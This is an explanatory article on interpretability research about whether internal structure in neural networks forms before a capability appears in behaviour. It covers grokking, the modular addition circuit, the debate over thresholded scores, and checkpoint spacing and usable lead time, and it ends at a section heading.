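# Evidence that internal structure changes before a capability appears in behaviour

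## How capabilities appear during training

Neural networks do not always acquire capabilities gradually during training. A model can score at chance on a task for most of a training run and then master it within a short stretch. In some cases, researchers have found measurable changes inside the network before its score improved. Someone who inspects the inside of a network might therefore learn of a new capability before any test of its outputs detects it.

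### Steps, losses and checkpoints

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. To train it, an algorithm compares the network's predictions on a batch of examples with the correct answers, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This is one training step, and a full run can take hundreds of thousands. A language model is trained this way on text, and its task is always to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

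Loss measures a model's error. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. Researchers track training loss on the examples the network learns from and test loss (often called validation loss) on examples it never learns from. A network that only memorises can drive its training loss close to zero while its test loss stays high. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of questions on which the model's top answer is correct. A model may raise the probability of the right answer from one in a thousand to one in five without gaining any accuracy, because another answer can still rank higher. Thresholds like this account for some of the sudden jumps in published results.

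A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at a given training step. With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can test the same model at many points in training. Much of the work on language models relies on Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the checkpoints along with the finished weights. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, one at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Such uneven spacing is typical. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), the researchers saved their model at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. They saved it more often at the start because behaviour changes fastest there, and they explain that saving every step would take too much computation and storage.

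Claims about which change came first are limited by the gap between checkpoints, which is 1,000 steps for most of a Pythia run. Noise makes the dates less certain still. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on a model for mathematics and search, ran the same benchmarks on 54 checkpoints from a single run and concluded that, on three of the benchmarks, the differences between neighbouring checkpoints were due as much to sampling noise as to real change. It averaged groups of five checkpoints before interpreting the curves. For most commercial models, outsiders have no series of checkpoints to study. Naomi Saphra, who has researched training dynamics for about a decade, says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* that even companies that allow some internal access rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one run of a large model is rarer still.

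### What researchers can measure inside a network

The weights at a checkpoint are fixed. Activations are the intermediate numbers that each layer computes from a particular input. A researcher can measure the weights directly, or feed in chosen inputs and record how the activations change.

Almost all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of component, attention heads and MLPs. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes how much weight to place on every token before it. People can plot the resulting table of weights, called the attention pattern, and often understand it at a glance. MLPs transform the information at each position separately. Both kinds of component add their outputs to a shared running total, which is a large part of why researchers can separate one component's contribution from another's.

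Individual neurons are awkward units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) prefer to speak of features in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a single direction in activation space, that corresponds to a concept. They also require that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour with respect to that concept. A circuit is a set of components and their connections that together carry out an identifiable computation.

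Studies in this literature often use probes and ablations. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. If a probe can identify the grammatical subject of a sentence from the activations in layer 5, those activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. An ablation tests whether the model uses an attention head or a direction in the activations. The researcher removes it or blanks it out and checks how the outputs change. Patching is a related method that replaces one component's activations or attention pattern with those from another input or checkpoint.

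Neither tool shows conclusively why a structure is there. In Quanta Magazine, Saphra gives the example of image classifiers, which develop neurons that fire strongly only for one class of picture, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers intervened during training to stop these neurons from forming, even though they look essential. She compares them to vestigial organs. Ablation can also mislead, because switching off a neuron with strong connections to the rest of the network does damage whatever that neuron's own function was. A structure that forms early is therefore only a candidate for the cause of a later capability until someone shows the connection.

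### Smooth averages, sudden gains

A language model's average loss usually falls smoothly during training, but its performance on a single task can jump suddenly. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models a simple task. The prompt is a sequence of numbers from 1 to 9 followed by the same sequence up to 8, and the model has to supply the 9. For a long stretch of training, the model gives the correct token a very low probability, which then rises sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

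They repeated the test on models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The jump came at different times in different runs, but sooner on average in larger models. All ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned the task during training, so the training recipe alone does not determine whether a smaller model gains the capability.

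Before the jump, the relevant attention heads spread their weight roughly evenly over the text. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another to the token due to be copied. Baherwani and colleagues patched attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, which recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that the attention patterns were what the earlier model lacked. But the patterns and the capability appeared in the same interval between checkpoints, so monitoring the attention heads would not have given any earlier warning than checking the model's answers.

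The average loss can fall smoothly even when individual skills improve abruptly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, explain that if each skill improves along an S-shaped curve, flat then steep then flat again, and the steep parts come at different times, the curves add up to a nearly smooth slope. The more skills there are, the harder each one is to see in the average. To recover the individual skills, they split the loss by example and by direction of movement in the space of weights, then grouped the examples whose losses fell together. In a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers, splitting by example alone separated the digit positions, but picking out the skill of carrying a digit required splitting by direction as well.

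A model's average loss can hide declines in ability as well as gains. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked the 160-million-weight Pythia model on a task where it must choose which of two people named in a sentence should come next. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the model's average loss on ordinary text fell steadily from 3.734 to 2.677, while its accuracy on the task dropped below chance and then recovered.

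### Grokking

The longest delays between learning the examples and learning the rule occur in grokking, where a network generalises to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported it in *Grokking*, from experiments on small networks at OpenAI. They took tables much like a multiplication table, each filled in by a rule, trained a network on some of the entries, and tested whether it could fill in the rest. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about a number only from the equations it occurred in.

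The best-known case in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" is division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that keeps only remainders. The network trained on half of the table of equations and was close to perfect on those entries in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the unseen entries stayed on a plateau, barely moving until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before it fell. Such curves are usually read as a sign of overfitting, so an engineer would have had good reason to stop the run.

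That thousandfold gap is partly due to the settings, which Power and colleagues chose to show how late generalisation can begin. They left out weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights and which they found very helpful for generalisation, and allowed ten times as many steps as in most of their other runs. The gap also depends heavily on the amount of data. On a different task, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table available, each 1 per cent cut in the training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose roughly together, without a long plateau.

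Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the algorithmic tasks where it was first seen. That they had to induce it is some reason to doubt that it happens routinely outside algorithmic tasks. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model trains on general text, also differs from training a small network on one table thousands of times. Barez and colleagues point to dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and note that nobody has shown that the numbers from grokking experiments carry over to pretraining.

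Some capabilities and internal structures develop gradually during training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) tracked how language models come to represent numbers internally during pretraining and found smooth improvement from the start, with no sudden transition. By contrast, when transformers were trained on three-digit addition, one random seed led to quick grokking and another to no generalisation. Where development is gradual, ordinary tests already give a fair idea of what is coming, so an internal measure adds less.

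During the plateau in grokking, the task score stays flat, but later work on modular addition found that the circuit for the general solution was growing the whole time. The claim examined here generalises from such findings: for at least some capabilities, an internal structure that the capability depends on forms measurably while the task score is still flat, and the score rises only later.

### Why earlier notice would be useful

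Developers test models during training partly to find out whether a dangerous capability is developing. Barez and colleagues argue that abrupt gains make a series of such tests less informative than it would be if capabilities improved steadily. When a small amount of extra training can produce a capability, failing to find it at an intermediate checkpoint gives only limited assurance about the final model. The number-repetition task is a harmless example, since a test one checkpoint before the jump would have found almost no sign of the ability.

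*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the success of scaling laws, which forecast a model's final loss from its size and computing budget. Laboratories use these forecasts to plan runs and to notice early when one is going wrong. Forecasts now exist for some benchmarks too, but not in any comparable form for most capabilities or most properties that matter to safety. Biderman and colleagues urge the field to study training rather than finished models, and they want to be able to act during a run. For instance, if a model is starting to memorise sensitive text, its developers could change the data before the memorisation sets in.

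*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying, one transition at a time, how structure forms in a network. It drew its mathematical tools from singular learning theory, which relates learning to the geometry of the loss. The aim was to detect structural changes as they happen and locate them in the weights, ideally so that developers could prevent a dangerous capability from forming or abort the run. *Developmental Interpretability*, a short entry on LessWrong, the forum where the proposal appeared, likewise gives the purpose as finding and preventing the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that the programme might fail because most important structures form gradually, with no distinct event to detect, or because transitions are so frequent that nobody could tell which ones deserve attention.

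In the comments on the proposal, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said he thought the case for it was stronger than its authors had made it. He reasoned that observers have time to extrapolate while a model changes slowly, so safety work most needs to catch the sudden transitions. Another commenter asked whether one could see what a network was about to grok before it did so. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of the proposal, replied that test performance lags behind the underlying transition, and that in the group's limited experience internal measures moved earlier. He did not know whether they moved early enough to catch a structure as it began to form.

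Two questions are still open. The first is how long before a capability appears in behaviour the internal structure changes, and whether that lead leaves enough time to act. The second, which is harder, is whether there is a detectable lead for capabilities that nobody expected. Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all the demonstrations are retrospective. Researchers take a finished model, work out how it performs a task, and then search the earlier checkpoints for the mechanism they already know. A developer in the middle of a training run has no finished mechanism to look for, and may not have thought of the capability at all.

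## What it means for structure to come before behaviour

To claim that structure came first, a researcher compares when the internal structure changed with when the behaviour appeared. Both times depend on what the researcher measures, how far the measurement must move before the change counts, and how often the researcher checks. Different choices can lengthen, shorten or reverse the lead, even within the same training run.

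### Onset and lead

Structure onset is the first training step at which a stated internal measure passes a stated threshold or reaches a turning point, such as its minimum. Behavioural onset is the first step at which a stated output measure passes a stated threshold and stays past it. The lead time is behavioural onset minus structure onset, and the lead ratio is behavioural onset divided by structure onset. If an internal measure passes its threshold at step 2,000 and accuracy passes 50 per cent at step 6,000, the lead time is 4,000 steps and the lead ratio is 3.

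The gap in steps and the ratio are best reported together, because each compensates for a weakness in the other. A gap of four thousand steps is most of a short run but only 0.4% of a million-step run. The ratio corrects for that, but it becomes unreliable when the structure forms near the start, because moving the structure onset from step 40 to step 20 doubles the ratio.

The condition "stays past it" guards against noise, but a researcher has to specify for how long. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers of six sizes on eight tasks, including copying, sorting and multiplication. He dated each capability to the first step at which accuracy reached 50 per cent and stayed at or above that level for three checkpoints in a row. His checkpoints are 100 steps apart early in training and 2,000 apart after step 50,000, so accuracy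 has to hold for 200 steps early on and 4,000 later.

The threshold also has to be well above chance. One of Billa's tasks is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and guessing gets half of these right. His models scored between 42 and 49 per cent on it at the last checkpoint before the recorded onset, so that onset may reflect little more than luck. On multi-digit arithmetic, a guess is almost always wrong, so 50 per cent is far above chance.

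### Four claims

People who say that structure comes before behaviour may be making any of four claims. The weakest is precedence, the claim only that the internal change happened earlier. To support it, a researcher needs checkpoints spaced more closely than the gap between the two changes, rules for deciding when each change began that were fixed before looking at the results, and several runs with different seeds. Even then, the two changes may be unrelated, since many things change early in training.

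A stronger claim is that the structure is part of the mechanism that later produces the capability. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, include this in their definition of a hidden progress measure, which must come before the sudden change, be causally linked to it, and vary more smoothly. Zhilin Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, also asks for interventions such as ablation or patching before attributing a new capability to a new mechanism. Ablating part of the finished model shows only that the finished structure matters. To establish a precursor, the researcher must also show that the earlier, partial structure grew into the finished one.

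A third claim is that the structure predicts when the capability will appear. To support it, a forecasting rule fixed on some runs must predict onset in other runs better than simple alternatives, such as the average onset in earlier runs. The test must include runs in which the capability never appears, like those of the smaller Pythia models that never learned to repeat a sequence of numbers. If the structure forms in those runs too, the rule will give false alarms. Prediction does not require a mechanism, since a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. Nanda and colleagues say they lack any general notion of a critical point that would let them predict when the jump will happen, although their measures change well before it.

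The strongest claim is that preventing the structure prevents the capability. To test it, a researcher has to block the structure during training, leave other learning intact, and check that the model does not reach the capability by another route. Billa tried a similar test on his smallest model, which has two layers, by freezing one layer at a time for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the output layer delayed three-digit addition by 14,000 steps, while freezing the input layer made it appear 8,000 steps earlier. With another seed, freezing either layer delayed addition, and in a six-layer model the effects had no consistent direction.

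The baseline was also unstable. Without any freezing, the small model learned three-digit addition at step 19,500 in this experiment but at step 7,500 in Billa's main runs. This gap is almost as large as the largest effect he reports. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable causal evidence.

### The objection from thresholded scores

All four claims assume that the behavioural onset marks a real change in the model. Researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent from small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these apparent jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

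Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that a model gets each token right with probability p and that a correct answer has L tokens. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with a probability of about p^L. As p rises smoothly, p^L stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. They admit that the errors are not independent, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones.

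They tested the idea on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on whole answers jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with size. Using more test questions, they also found that the smaller models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, two pass-or-fail scores accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities.

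Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to a single model during training. For example, a model's per-token accuracy might rise in a straight line from 0.1 to 1.0 over 10,000 steps on a task with ten-token answers.

| Training step | Per-token accuracy | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.28 | 0.0003% |
| 4,000 | 0.46 | 0.04% |
| 6,000 | 0.64 | 1.2% |
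| 8,000 | 0.82 | 14% |
| 9,000 | 0.91 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 100% |

This model has no hidden structure, and nothing sudden happens in it. Its per-token accuracy passes 0.5 at about step 4,400. Exact match, the share of whole answers that are correct, passes 0.5 only at about step 9,300, when per-token accuracy reaches 0.933. Anyone who treated per-token accuracy as an internal measure and exact match as behaviour would still report a lead of about 4,800 steps and a lead ratio of 2.1.

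The size of this false lead depends on the scoring. It is zero with one-token answers and about 5,200 steps with twenty-token answers. With ten-token answers, the lead shrinks to about 3,300 steps if 10 per cent exact match counts as the onset, and to about 1,500 if 1 per cent does. Real studies can have the same problem. Billa compares a probe's accuracy on single tokens with the model's accuracy on whole answers, so part of the gap he finds may come from the scoring.

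Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a jump which looks unpredictable under one score may be predictable under another. They do not claim that every jump is an artefact, and they say explicitly that language models may have emergent abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues do not forbid pass-or-fail scores either.

Later work has found jumps that remain when the measure changes. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. They scored the models by accuracy, by the probability given to the correct choice, and by the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answers. All three scores began to improve only once the model's pretraining loss fell below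 a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of thresholded scores and uses continuous internal measures, but still reports discontinuous changes.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers that differed only in their random seed. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that could not. To check that the split was not an artefact of exact-match scoring, they switched to a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the two groups remained. They found a similar split in 80 partly reinitialised copies of a 500-million-weight language model that they retrained on text mixed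 with MMLU questions.

This is good evidence that a model can really have or lack a capability, but it concerns the final state of each run, so it shows little about when anything changed during training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys the debate, including whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears suddenly under a pass-or-fail score and gradually under a finer one. For working out whether structure came first, and by how long, that label matters less than whether the outputs had already begun to change when the structure formed.

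### Log-probability against accuracy

At every checkpoint, Billa recorded the model's accuracy and the average log-probability it gave to each correct token. Log-probability crossed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50 per cent. Both measures come from the model's outputs, so the choice of score alone can produce a lead ratio of that size. The imaginary model above shows a similar lead if its per-token accuracy is also the probability it gives to the correct token. Its log-probability then passes the midpoint at about step 2,400, nearly four times earlier than exact match passes 50 per cent.

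Billa nevertheless dates capabilities by accuracy. When log-probability reaches its midpoint, accuracy is typically between 0 and 15 per cent, so the model still cannot do the task. An accuracy of 50 per cent is easy to interpret because it means the model succeeds at least as often as it fails.

A short calculation supports his reason. His models choose among 41 characters, so uniform guessing gives each a probability of 1 in 41. A model that has learned only that answers consist of digits can give each digit a probability of 1 in 10. This raises the log-probability of the correct digit about 38 per cent of the way from uniform guessing to certainty, even though the model knows no arithmetic.

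His choice still affects the result. The main internal event he studies is an early collapse in the number of dimensions that a model's activations occupy. The table shows how often that number reached its lowest point before the behavioural onset on the harder tasks, in his smallest model and in the largest one he compared this way.

| Output measure that sets the behavioural onset | Typical accuracy then | Collapse came first, 405,000 weights | Collapse came first, 85 million weights |
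|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability 25% of the way to its final value | 0–10% | 0% | 0% |
| Log-probability 50% of the way | 0–15% | 100% | 22% |
| Log-probability 75% of the way | 30–65% | 100% | 78% |
| Log-probability 90% of the way | 50–90% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of 50% | 50% | 100% | 89% |

Elsewhere Billa reports that the collapse came first in 100 per cent of cases at every size, but that count covers only the middle of three difficulty levels. By the most sensitive measure in the table, the outputs had always started to change before the collapse reached its lowest point. Some of that early change must be the model learning what answers look like, so this measure probably dates the capability too early, while accuracy probably dates it too late. If a study reports the lead against both measures, readers can see how much of it comes from the scoring.

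Averages can hide changes in the outputs too, so Zhilin Zhao recommends scoring easy and hard questions separately, varying the prompts and using a continuous score before accepting that a jump is real.

### Events that are always early

The collapse also illustrates a problem that better scoring cannot fix. It happens within the first 200 to 1,000 steps on every task and in every model Billa trained, so it comes before anything the model learns later. Billa finds that it comes before models learn any of the hard tasks, but often not before they learn the easy ones. But he sorted the tasks into easy and hard by when the models learned them relative to this early period, so the collapse was almost bound to come before the hard ones.

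An event fixed by the training schedule would pass the same test. In Billa's runs, the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, rises for the first 1,000 steps and then declines. At the middle difficulty level, none of his six models learned addition, modular arithmetic or multiplication before step 2,600. The end of the learning-rate rise therefore precedes all 18 onsets, just as the collapse does, even though it isn't a sign that a model is about to learn multiplication.

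One weakness of the longest lead in Billa's paper is that its length depends on which points one measures between. In the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, activations on a set of logical deduction problems collapsed by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was zero up to step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at step 143,000, the end of training. Billa gives the lead as roughly 49,000 steps, which matches the gap between the recovery and the 24 per cent mark. Under the 50 per cent threshold he used for his own models, the lead would be about 142,000 steps. The lead ratio, which divides the step of the 24 per cent mark by the step of the structural change, is about 50 counting from the recovery and over 1,500 counting from the lowest point.

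For such an event to count as a warning, something about it has to vary with the capability. For example, it might come later in runs where the capability comes later, or not occur in runs where the capability never arrives. Billa checked whether early measurements of dimensionality predicted the order in which a model learned its tasks. The measurements separated hard tasks from easy ones about 93 per cent of the time, but within each group they predicted the order no better than chance.

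### Measures that depend on the finished network

Some internal measures can be computed only after training ends. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that learns modular addition using a handful of wave frequencies. One of their measures, restricted loss, keeps only the frequencies that the finished network uses, so they could compute it for every earlier checkpoint only after the run had ended and they had worked out the network's method.

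A measure defined with hindsight is acceptable for claims about precedence and mechanism, since both concern the past, but prediction requires a measure that uses only what is known at the time. Hindsight also makes precedence easier to find. A network that ends up solving the task usually comes to resemble its final state gradually, so a measure of that resemblance is likely to rise before the score does. One useful control is to compute the same measure for frequencies that the network never adopted.

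Less obvious cases of hindsight are common. Billa's log-probability midpoint depends on the final value, which is unknown until the run ends. An observer can recognise the lowest point of a collapse only after recovery begins.

### Checkpoint spacing and usable lead

When a training run saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a structure or capability that first appears at one checkpoint formed at some point in the preceding 1,000 steps. If both first appear at the same checkpoint, either could have come first, by up to 1,000 steps. If the structure appears one checkpoint earlier, it could have formed anywhere from almost 0 to almost 2,000 steps before the capability. This is why researchers cannot tell from the number-repetition task in Pythia whether the attention patterns or the capability came first. To find out, they would have to retrain through that interval and save more often.

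Someone watching a live run faces a further delay, because they have to measure the structure, confirm it and work out what it means. The usable lead is the lead time that remains after that. Suppose the lead is 1,600 steps, checkpoints are saved every 500 steps, and the structure must be present in three checkpoints in a row to be confirmed. If it forms just after a save, almost 500 steps pass before the first checkpoint that contains it and another 1,000 before the third, which leaves little more than 100 steps before the capability appears. At best, the structure forms exactly at a checkpoint and 600 steps remain.

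Published lead times leave this delay out, because researchers date an onset to the first confirming checkpoint. A behavioural test under the same rule would also confirm the capability late, 1,000 to 1,500 steps after it appeared, so the internal measure still gives notice about 1,600 steps sooner than the test. But a developer who wants to act before the model has the capability can count on only 100 steps.

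Analysing the checkpoints also takes time. On Billa's smallest model, computing the number of dimensions takes about a second per checkpoint. Training his probes took about 146 hours of processor time for 1,130 checkpoints, or nearly eight minutes each, while all the training runs in the same compute budget took about 10 hours. At the average pace of those runs, a model would advance about 15,000 steps in the time needed to probe one checkpoint. This delay did not matter to Billa, who was working on saved models, but during live training a lead of 1,600 steps would be over long before the probing finished.

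When the measure is fast, saving checkpoints more often recovers most of the lead. In the example, saving every 100 steps would cut the confirmation delay to between 200 and 300 steps and leave at least 1,300 steps for analysis and action, but it would require storing five times as many copies of the model.

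## Modular addition and measures built from a known solution

Modular addition is the best-documented case of structure forming while the task score stays flat, because researchers know how the finished network gets its answers. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so 50 plus 80 gives 17. They worked out the method the network had learned, then measured how much of it was in place earlier in training.

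Nanda and colleagues' main network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It receives the two numbers as arbitrary symbols and gives each of the 113 possible answers a raw score, called a logit, which a standard formula converts into a probability. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW, a common optimisation algorithm, with a weight decay of 1. Each training step used the whole training set, so one step is also one epoch, a full pass through the training data. The network soon got every training pair right, but it did poorly on unseen pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent.

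### Adding by rotation

If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, they sit about 3.19 degrees apart, so 50 is a turn of 159 degrees and 80 is a turn of 255 degrees. Together the turns make 414 degrees, which is one full circle plus 54 degrees. The full circle is equivalent to subtracting 113, so the final position is 17, the remainder when 50 + 80 is divided by 113.

The network does this at several frequencies at once. At frequency k, each step around the circle is k times as large, or w = 2πk/113 radians. The main network uses five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At each one, the calculation for inputs a and b has three stages.

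1. The embedding, a table that assigns each symbol a list of 128 numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the two inputs on the circle.
2. The attention heads and MLP neurons multiply these coordinates and combine the products into the coordinates of the sum:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
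3. The output weights compare that point with every candidate answer c:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The last expression equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other candidate. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps at that frequency make almost exactly a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. When the network adds the five waves together, the correct answer scores well above the rest.

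Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits increased the loss substantially, and removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70 per cent. They trained four more networks with different random seeds and found that these used the same method with different frequencies. Removing the key frequencies from those networks raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, compared with 4.7 for guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

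### Restricted and excluded loss

A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the logits for all 12,769 pairs, then recalculated the loss with some frequencies removed. Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies and shows how well the general method would do by itself. Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and shows how well the network would do from memory.

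The two measures distinguish the general solution from memorisation because the general solution uses only a few frequencies. Memorised answers follow no regular pattern, so they should be spread across all the frequencies, and removing a few should have little effect on them. Nanda and colleagues calculate excluded loss on the training pairs because memorised answers are of little use on other pairs.

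The two measures divide the main run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the network still gets the training pairs right but relies less and less on memory to do so. If structure onset is when excluded loss starts to rise, and behavioural onset is when test loss starts to fall, the onsets are at steps 1,400 and 9,400, which gives a lead time of 8,000 steps and a lead ratio of 6.7. Restricted loss starts to fall at some point during circuit formation, so by that measure the lead is at most 8,000 steps.

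Test loss, a continuous measure, also stays flat during circuit formation. If the network had been getting gradually closer to the right answers on unseen pairs, its test loss should have been falling. This partly answers the objection that apparent jumps come from pass-or-fail scoring.

But restricted and excluded loss are both calculated from logits, which are outputs, so the outputs had begun to change long before the ordinary test loss improved. Someone who knew which frequencies to check and had the logits for every pair of inputs could have seen the change without looking inside the network. The evidence from the weights is mixed. Their total size starts to fall during circuit formation, but they become concentrated on a few frequencies mainly during cleanup, when the test loss is already dropping.

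### Why the score lags behind the circuit

The general method and the memorised answers both contribute to the logits. On a training pair, both favour the correct answer. On an unseen pair, the memorised answers add noise that can outweigh the general method's correct but still weak signal. Calculating restricted loss effectively removes that noise, and restricted loss improves before test loss does. This is good evidence that the noise accounts for at least some of the delay in test loss improving.

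Weight decay eventually removes the noise, because the general method needs less total weight than memorisation to fit the training pairs equally well. Once the training loss is near zero, the network can reduce its weights further by relying more on the general method. When Nanda and colleagues switched weight decay off, the network did not generalise and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed.

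They also report that stronger weight decay shortens the delay. They give average times of about 3,000, 5,000 to 10,000, and 20,000 epochs for three strengths, but the text pairs the shortest time with the weakest weight decay. That contradicts their statement and the caption to their graph, so they probably swapped the first and last times.

Other experiments show that networks can grok without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking when they replaced it with moderate dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, but never when they replaced it with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Power and colleagues had already seen grokking without weight decay in a run of a million steps, 25 times as long as Nanda and colleagues' runs.

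The amount of training data has an even larger effect on the delay. Networks trained on 30 to 50 per cent of the pairs grokked, and those with less data took longer. With 60 per cent or more they generalised immediately, so there was no delay during which an internal measure could change first. With 10 or 20 per cent, they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs.

Nanda and colleagues found the same dependence on limited data in three other tasks, including the addition of five-digit numbers. When every training step used new sums, training and test loss fell together, though in sudden drops. When the network trained on only 700 sums, it grokked. A delay caused by memorised answers therefore requires a training set small enough to memorise. A language model that trains on most of its text only once may still improve abruptly, but any lag between structure and behaviour would need another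 explanation.

### Competing circuits

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) give a more general version of this account. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. They argue that grokking occurs when three conditions hold: the network can either memorise or generalise, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. In a simple simulation with all three conditions, test loss fell late. Test loss never fell when they made the generalising circuit less efficient, and it fell at once when they made both circuits equally quick to learn.

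Varma and colleagues' theory also predicts a critical training-set size below which memorisation is the more efficient solution. This is because a memorising circuit needs more weight for each new example, while a general circuit already covers it. They tested the prediction on addition modulo 113 by training a network on all the pairs and then continuing with only some of them. When fewer than a certain number of pairs remained, the network stopped generalising and its test accuracy fell almost to zero. As they had predicted, the strength of weight decay did not affect the final accuracy.

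They also trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs each, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling test accuracy, as if the two circuits were evenly matched. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. The networks Nanda and colleagues trained on 20 per cent of the pairs had about 2,550 examples, so by this account they would probably have generalised eventually.

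These results strongly support the weight decay explanation, because Varma and colleagues predicted behaviour that nobody had reported before. But they explain little about the length of the lead. Varma and colleagues assume that the general circuit is learned more slowly, but don't explain why. They also list as an open question why the delay grows so steeply when there is less data. They accept that their account is incomplete, since grokking can happen without weight decay, and suggest that gradient descent itself may have an effect similar to that of weight decay.

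Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found competition of this kind on sparse parity, a task where the answer depends on a few unidentified bits of a longer string. Six to eight of the network's 1,000 neurons controlled its answers once training had finished. The timing was different, however, because the weights of those neurons were about the same size as the others until slightly before the network generalised, when they grew rapidly. The number of neurons that mattered to the output fell at the same time as the test loss.

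The size of a neuron's weights may be too crude a measure to detect a partly built circuit, or the circuit for parity may really form late. Neither team applied the other's measure to its own network, so their results do not show which explanation is correct. Both studies support the idea that circuits compete, but only the modular addition study shows the general circuit growing throughout a long plateau.

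Merrill and colleagues also found that the early network does more than memorise. They trained a transformer on modular addition, and its accuracy on unseen pairs rose above chance well before it grokked. This accuracy matched the share of test pairs it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example. On division, where order matters, accuracy stayed near zero. A test score can therefore plateau above chance because the network has learned a simpler rule.

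### Replication on permutations

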